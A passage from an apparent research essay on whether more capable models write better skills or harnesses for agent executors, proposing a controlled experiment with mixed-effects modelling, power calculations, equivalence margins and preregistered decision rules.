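Code has an advantage here because it can work without relying on the executor. In Tsui and colleagues' experiment, almost every agent for ALFWorld's simulated household chores ended up as a fixed program that never called the executor, and the average score rose from 57.8 to 99.8 percent. Such a program can fully reflect the guide's ability, whereas a skill's effect also depends on the executor that uses it. But the guide has then effectively done the job itself, so "guidance" is a loose description of the result.

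### Statistical precision

Lin and colleagues' experiment was too noisy to reliably detect a gap of 2 or 3 points between guides, and averaging the scores over the whole run made the gaps look smaller. If a gap grows evenly from zero, its average is half its final size, so a reported gap of 3 points could mean a gap of 6 by the end of the run.

Even so, noise can't explain why the two results differ. A final gap of 12 points would appear as about 6, and seven guides that far apart would be unlikely to finish within 3.1 points of each other on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 came first in seven of eight comparisons in HarnessOpt-Bench, so its lead there is unlikely to be luck either.

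Chance better explains some of the smaller disagreements. With only five guides, Huang and colleagues' ranking can't distinguish a weak positive link from a weak negative one. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* reports gains of 10.0 and 6.7 points on the tasks used to choose between versions of a skill. If all the versions were equally good, picking the one with the best score would still produce a gain of at least 10.0 points 27 percent of the time and at least 6.7 points 74 percent of the time. On new tasks, one of the two chosen skills scored 5 points below the original and the other matched it.

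### Common findings and open differences

In nearly all of these studies, solving tasks and guiding others are partly separate abilities. Of the models Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 was the best at spreadsheet tasks and the worst at writing skills for them. Very weak models often can't guide at all, but how capable a model must be depends on the procedure. Qwen3.5-9B failed to follow Huang and colleagues' steps, but in Dumitrescu and colleagues' system it wrote prompts that raised its own score on a fact-checking test from 36.9 to 57.1 percent.

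The studies also agree that the executor limits how much guidance can help, and that guidance can harm some pairings even when it helps on average. A quarter of Huang and colleagues' pairings did worse with a skill than without one.

Freedom to search and a weak starting harness could together explain most of the conflict between Lin and colleagues' result and HarnessOpt-Bench. Each explanation is supported by a test that kept the guides the same, while most of the other explanations either lack such a test or fail it. But Xue and Yang tested free search only on text skills, and Ursekar and colleagues varied the starting point only for whole harnesses. None of these studies gave the same guides both a skill file and a whole harness to edit under the same search rules, so the separate effect of freedom to edit is still unknown.

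Several smaller differences have no good explanation yet. Stronger guides did better on MCP-Atlas but not on software bugs. In Huang and colleagues' study, the smaller GPT and Gemini models wrote skills that were more useful on average than those written by the larger ones. In Zhong and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10 points higher than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash when it reviewed its own attempts, but 11 points lower when a teacher gave hints. The teacher's hints should have been at least as informative as the model's own review, and the published results don't show why the larger model used them so poorly.

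## How to test the claim

A decisive test would vary only the guide and keep everything else the same, including what the guides may edit, how freely they may search and where they start. In the version described here, the guides edit skills. Repeating the test with the same guides editing whole harnesses would isolate the effect of letting them edit more.

The test takes 132,000 agent runs. That is a lot, but the December edition of ShellBench used 84,600, and Bjarnason and colleagues used 60,000 just to measure noise.

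### Guides, executors and tasks

The test uses twelve models as guides. Five are successive releases from one family, to test whether each step up in capability helps. The other seven come from at least four other developers. If all the models came from one family, a trait of that company's models, such as writing longer procedures with each release, could be mistaken for an effect of capability.

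Four executors, from weak to strong, each use every guide's skills, so a guide can't look good merely because it suits one executor. The executors' versions, harness and settings stay the same throughout, so an improvement in an executor can't be mistaken for better guidance.

A guide may write a good skill on one try and a poor one on the next, so each guide writes 12 drafts. It works from 12 bundles of logs that the four executors produced on practice tasks. All guides get the same bundles and instructions, so the logs can't cause a difference between guides. Each executor then attempts half of the 300 test tasks once with each draft. For each pairing of guide and executor, that makes six attempts per task, or 1,800 in total.

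The models run at their usual temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero, and one model's success rate in one harness fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, also advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise.

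The test tasks fall into three difficulty bands of 100 tasks each. To set the bands, several reference models, which play no other part in the test, attempt every task. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, then estimates each task's difficulty by fitting an S-shaped success curve to the results. Human labels would be a poor basis for the bands. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, found that question writers' difficulty labels for a set of hard science questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models.

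One reference model isn't enough to calibrate difficulty bands. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, calibrated some of its bands on Qwen3.5-27B. For one type of puzzle, the bands also worked for DeepSeek, which solved 64, 38 and 19 percent of the easy, medium and hard puzzles. For an English cipher puzzle, DeepSeek solved 93, 91 and 49 percent, so the easy and medium bands were about equally hard for it.

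### Four controls

Each executor also works under four other conditions:

1. No guidance. Without this baseline, the test could rank the guides but couldn't detect that all of them do harm. All 12 guides share it, so an error here shifts every guidance gain at once. It therefore gets 20 attempts per task instead of six.
2. Human guidance. A specialist writes skills from the same logs. If neither the specialist nor any model improves the scores, the tasks probably leave little for guidance to add, and a tie between the guides means nothing.
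3. The executor's own guidance. The executor writes skills from the same logs and then uses them. This separates the value of a stronger guide from the value of reviewing the logs at all.
4. Irrelevant text of equal length. A longer prompt can change an agent's behavior whatever the text is about, and this control measures that effect.

The irrelevant text must contain no instructions, so a page on the geology of a river would work but a skill for another task would not. When Gan and colleagues gave a web agent a sentence of guidance that was correct for a different step, its accuracy fell sharply. Any guidance would look excellent compared with a control like that. For whole harnesses, the equivalent control is an edit that changes the code but not what it does.

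### Keeping the measurements apart

The guides' capability has to be measured on tasks outside the test. A model that saw the test tasks in training would score well on them and might also write remembered answers into its skills. Memorization would then raise both its score and the quality of its guidance, even if the model were no more capable.

A noisy measure of capability causes the opposite error, because it hides a real effect. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed about 30,000 agent runs to see how far benchmark scores reflect lasting differences between models. They express this as a reliability between 0 and 1. For ranking the models themselves, single benchmarks ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Noise in the capability measure flattens the measured slope roughly in proportion to its reliability:

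measured effect ≈ true effect × reliability

Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 for tasks from one benchmark and 0.75 for the same number of tasks spread over nine benchmarks. A true effect of 2 points would appear as 0.9 points with one benchmark and 1.5 with nine. A few tasks from each of many benchmarks therefore measure a guide better than one benchmark run in full. About 14 tasks from each of the nine would reach a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,000, while the full set cost more than $47,000.

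The baseline needs fresh runs, because reusing the runs that sorted tasks into bands can make a useless skill look helpful. If an executor passes a task half the time, it will fail three attempts in a row one time in eight, and the task will be placed in the hard band with a score of zero. When the executor tries again with a useless skill, it will still pass half the time, so the skill will appear to have added 50 points.

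The guides never see the test tasks. Ursekar and colleagues enforced this by keeping those tasks out of the guide's working environment, which is safer than telling the guide not to look. Every guide gets the same spending limit, so a better result can't come from spending more. The researchers also record how many tokens each executor uses. If one guide's skills make an executor use twice as many tokens, the fair comparison is with an unguided executor that is also allowed twice as many.

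Finally, the runs from all conditions take place in random order. Websites, servers and hosted models change from week to week, and in early tests by Gan and colleagues, the same agent's scores differed by up to 20 points between two installations of the same benchmark. If one guide's runs were all in March and another's were all in April, a change in the test setup between those months could determine which guide scored higher.

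### The statistical model

Each run ends in a pass or a fail, and the chance of a pass depends on the executor, the task and the guidance. A mixed-effects logistic model estimates all of these together. "Logistic" means that it adds up effects on the log-odds of success. "Mixed" means that it combines fixed effects, which the researchers want to know individually, with random effects, which describe how much a sample of tasks or guides varies. With *p* for the chance of a pass:

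ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = a + b·D + t + G × (g + c·C + d·C + h·D + k·C·D + u + v + w)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | How well this executor does alone on a medium task |
| b·D | Effect of the task's difficulty D, which is 0 for a medium task (b differs by executor) |
| t | Random effect of the task: the part of its difficulty that D misses |
| G | 1 with a model's guidance, 0 without guidance |
| g | Effect of an average guide on this executor |
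| c·C | Effect of the guide's capability C, averaged over executors. C is 0 for an average guide and 1 for a guide one standard deviation better |
| d·C | How much more or less the guide's capability matters for this executor |
| h·D | Whether guidance helps this executor more on harder tasks |
| k·C·D | Whether the guide's capability matters more on harder tasks |
| u | Random effect of the guide: how far it is better or worse than its capability predicts |
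| v | Random effect of the draft |
| w | Random effect of the match: how well guidance in general, and this guide's in particular, suits this task |

The other three controls each get an effect of their own in place of the bracket.

Hardy and colleagues fit a model of this type to agent leaderboards and point out that it is a form of item response theory. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) likewise treats a coding agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a harness part, and tests this on results held back from the fitting. NIST's full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends such models for ordinary benchmarks, partly because they often give narrower error bars. However, they require more assumptions. Here, for example, the model assumes that the effect of capability changes steadily with difficulty. The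 group should check this by also fitting the three bands separately.

Each strength of "reliably" corresponds to a different part of the equation:

- Better on average: c is above zero.
- Better at every step up in capability: no single slope can answer this, so the researchers replace c·C with a separate effect for each release, and all four differences between neighbors have to be positive.
- Better at every difficulty: c + k·D is above zero in each band. The interaction k is not enough by itself. A negative k means only that capability matters less on hard tasks, and it may still matter there.
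- Never harmful: the bracket as a whole is at or above zero for every guide, executor and band. This includes g, which the other three versions don't use.

The model estimates effects in log-odds, but the decision rules are easier to set in percentage points. To convert, the researchers use the fitted model to predict each executor's chance of success on each task with each guide, then average the differences between guides. The conversion never changes the sign of an effect on a single task.

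### More guides or more runs

With 1,800 runs per pairing, the test measures each guide quite precisely, but it includes only 12 guides, and the claim is about capable models in general.

Guides of equal capability will differ for other reasons, such as how their developers trained them to write. Call the standard deviation of those differences τ. The uncertainty of the capability effect is then approximately:

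standard error = √(τ² + *s*²) ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the guides' C from their mean)

Here *s* is the noise left in one guide's average from its runs and drafts. More runs and drafts shrink *s* but not τ. Only more guides, or guides further apart in capability, increase the sum in the denominator. Hardy and colleagues found the same limit with harnesses. Most of their benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, and even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. On one web benchmark, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

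Suppose that τ is 2 points and that each standard deviation of capability truly adds 2 points. With no noise from runs or drafts at all, the results would be:

| Number of guides | 95% interval around the effect (points) | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±3.2 | 29% |
| 8 | ±1.9 | 60% |
| 12 | ±1.3 | 85% |
| 18 | ±1.0 | 97% |

An experiment with five guides, the number in both Huang and colleagues' skill study and HarnessOpt-Bench, would usually miss an effect of this size, however long it ran. With the 12 guides here and realistic noise, the chance of detecting it is about 81 percent. Doubling the number of guides would narrow the interval by about 36 percent, while infinitely many runs and drafts would narrow it by only about 5 percent.

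The value of τ is a guess, and an estimate from a pilot should replace it. The calculation also treats the 12 guides as independent, but five of them are releases of one model family, so the true precision is somewhat lower.

The analysis should include a random effect for the guide. Without it, the analysis would treat tens of thousands of runs as independent evidence about capability, and its interval would shrink to about ±0.2 points. If τ were 2 points and capability had no true effect, the analysis would still detect an effect about 73 percent of the time.

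### How many runs two guides need

Comparing two particular guides is a simpler problem, and there the number of runs does matter. Because both guides share the same baseline, the difference between their guidance gains is just the difference between the two success rates. The standard formula is:

runs per guide = (z₁ + z₂)² × (V₁ + V₂) ÷ δ²

δ is the difference to detect. V₁ and V₂ are the variances of a single run's result under each guide. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and z₂ = 0.84 gives 80 percent power, meaning that the test will detect a true difference of δ four times out of five.

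A pass-or-fail result with success rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 near 50 percent. For a 3-point difference:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360 independent runs per guide

"Independent" means that every run uses a fresh task. Much of the variance then comes from some tasks being easier than others. If both guides face the same fixed tasks equally often, those differences cancel, and what remains is the variation between repeated runs of one task. With an average within-task variance of 0.10:

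(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,740 runs per guide

Several sources support a within-task variance near 0.10. Bjarnason and colleagues typically found a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points over 500 tasks, which implies 0.015² × 500, or 0.11. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), and their figures for GPT-5 on GAIA's hardest questions imply about 0.09. A pilot with three runs per task can give a rough value. If a task's success probability is *p*, the chance of a mixed result in three runs is 3*p*(1 − *p*), so the within-task variance is a third of the share of tasks with mixed results. On ShellBench that share averaged 33 percent, which gives 0.11.

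The next table applies the same arithmetic to other differences. Its last column gives the number of runs needed to show that two equally good guides are within that many points of each other.

| Difference or margin (points) | Runs per guide, fresh tasks | Runs per guide, fixed tasks | To show equality, fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,200 | 15,700 | 17,100 |
| 2 | 9,810 | 3,920 | 4,280 |
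| 3 | 4,360 | 1,740 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 1,570 | 630 | 690 |
| 10 | 390 | 160 | 170 |

The saving from fixed tasks has a cost, because the result then applies only to those tasks. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. For the wider claim, Miller gives a formula that counts tasks instead of runs:

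number of tasks = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + V₁ ÷ K + V₂ ÷ K) ÷ δ²

K is the number of attempts per task with each guide, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the guides. Suppose that one guide is better on some tasks and worse on others, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 490 tasks with six attempts each, and about 200 tasks even with unlimited attempts. The 300 tasks here can detect a difference of about 3.8 points for any one executor. (Miller's own example arrives at 969 questions by setting ω² to 1/9. The assumptions he states actually give 1/12, and so 727.)

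If new tasks cost no more than repeat attempts, a fixed budget is best spent on more tasks. In a 400-run example from Mustahsan and colleagues, trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than trying 10 tasks 40 times each. Tasks that come in families, such as six versions of one spreadsheet problem, provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

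None of these formulas accounts for variation among a guide's drafts. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 3-point difference between two guides takes about seven drafts from each, even with unlimited runs. The 12 drafts here, averaged over four executors, give about 87 percent power on the fixed tasks.

### When two guides look the same

A claim of "no difference" between two guides needs an equivalence test, because a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that they are equal. The test uses a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter. It has two parts, one to rule out that the first guide is better by the margin or more, and one to rule out the same for the second guide. Both parts succeed at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

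Researchers have to base the margin on something other than the data and set it in advance, since anyone who picks it after seeing the results can make any two guides count as equivalent. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example. Patients with back pain mark their pain on a 100-millimeter line, and they start to report feeling slightly better when their mark moves by 9 millimeters, so that is the smallest difference worth finding. For guides, the margin is the number of extra successes that would justify the price of the more expensive model.

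People rarely set a numerical margin in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found none with a margin set beforehand.

The sample-size formula changes slightly:

runs per guide = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (V₁ + V₂) ÷ margin²

For a 3-point margin and fixed tasks, this gives about 1,900 runs per guide. Singh's version uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 and is supposed to give 80 percent power, but it gives only 60 percent if the two guides are truly equal, because the test can fail on either side. If the guides truly differ by 1 point, the same margin takes about 3,100 runs per guide.

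Very large tests run into a different problem, because in them even trivial differences become significant. *NOLLI* compared 12 models on English and Korean versions of its puzzles and found a significant gap for four of them. All four gaps were below 5 points, well inside the benchmark's margin of 10. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study with more than 11,000 paired trials, reports the tightest margin that its data support. For two guides that would be:

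tightest margin = size of the observed difference + 1.645 × its standard error

With an observed difference of 0.8 points and a standard error of 1.1, the smallest margin at which the two guides would pass an equivalence test is 2.6 points. A reader can treat them as equal if only differences of 5 points or more matter, but not if a 2-point difference does. This figure is useful alongside a margin set in advance but doesn't replace one.

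Showing that capability makes no difference to guidance requires an equivalence test of the slope, with each guide counted as one observation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) handles a similar problem correctly. It compares two methods on ten models, averages the repeated runs within each model, and counts ten observations. Suppose the equivalence margin is 1.5 points per standard deviation of capability, or 3 points between a guide one standard deviation above average and a guide one standard deviation below. If τ is 2 points and there is no true effect, 12 guides would establish equivalence only about half the time, and reaching 80 percent would take about 18. A group that expects to find no effect therefore needs more guides than one that hopes to find a large effect.

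### Looking for harm

Twelve guides, four executors and three bands make 144 groups in which guidance might do harm. If guidance had no effect, testing each group at the 5 percent level would still flag about seven by chance. If a paper reported only those seven, they would look like real effects.

A second round of runs solves this. Testers first flag every group in which guidance looks harmful at the 5 percent level. They then run those groups again, with and without guidance, and count only the new runs. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm in the second round below 5 percent. It orders the groups by *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if guidance did no harm. The smallest *p*-value must fall below 5 percent divided by the number of groups retested, the next below 5 percent divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails.

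Without the second round, Holm's method would have to cover all 144 groups at once, and the test would reliably detect only losses of about 6 points or more. Either way, the estimates should come from the single fitted model. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, does this when it compares systems on each type of task, so that all the comparisons use the same adjustment for question difficulty.

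An average can also hide harm to single tasks. Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model scored the same as the original, and in 128 of them the two got different questions right. With agents, much of this change in which tasks succeed would occur even without guidance, so detecting harm to a single task takes many attempts. About 14 attempts with guidance and 14 without will usually reveal a drop in success rate from 90 to 50 percent, while a drop from 60 to 50 percent takes about 300 of each.

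A test can therefore refute the claim that guidance is never harmful, but it can't fully confirm it. At most, the data can show that any harm is smaller than a set margin, for example that guidance lowers no executor's score by 3 points or more in any band. If guidance adds 5 points everywhere, this test would almost certainly show that any harm is below that margin. If guidance adds nothing in some groups, the test would probably be inconclusive for a few of them.

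### Rules set in advance

The group publishes its rules and analysis code before the first test run, dates any later change, and releases the result of every run. The table uses the margins given above, 1.5 points for the slope and 3 points for a step between releases or a loss. A result that fits no cell in the table is undecided.

| Version of the claim | Confirmed | Limited | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
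| Better on average | The 95% interval for the slope lies above zero, and the 90% interval reaches 1.5 points or more | The slope is above zero but shown to be under 1.5 points, or it is positive for some executors and negative for others | The 95% interval doesn't lie above zero, and the 90% interval lies wholly below 1.5 points |
| Better at every step up | All four steps between releases are positive | The newest release beats the oldest, but at least one step is undecided | One step is a fall, after Holm's correction, or a plateau: no significant rise, and a 90% interval within 3 points of zero |
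| Better at every difficulty | The slope is positive in all three bands | It is positive in one or two bands and undecided in the rest | In at least one band, the slope meets the rule for refuting the average |
| Never harmful | Only with a margin: a loss of 3 points or more is ruled out in all 144 groups | Some groups are undecided, and no harm survives the retest | Harm in at least one group survives the retest |

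The claim about every step will be the hardest to confirm, because four separate tests have to succeed. If each release truly adds 3 points, all four tests will succeed roughly 70 percent of the time. If each adds 1.5 points, for a total gain of 6, all four will succeed less than 5 percent of the time.

The controls can undermine a favorable result. If irrelevant text raises scores as much as the skills do, the gain doesn't come from what the guides wrote. If the skills that executors write for themselves work as well as the best guide's, a more capable guide may write better skills than a weaker one and still not be worth paying for. If the best guide's lead over the unguided executor disappears once the executor gets the same number of tokens, the lead came from extra computation, which a company can buy without a guide.
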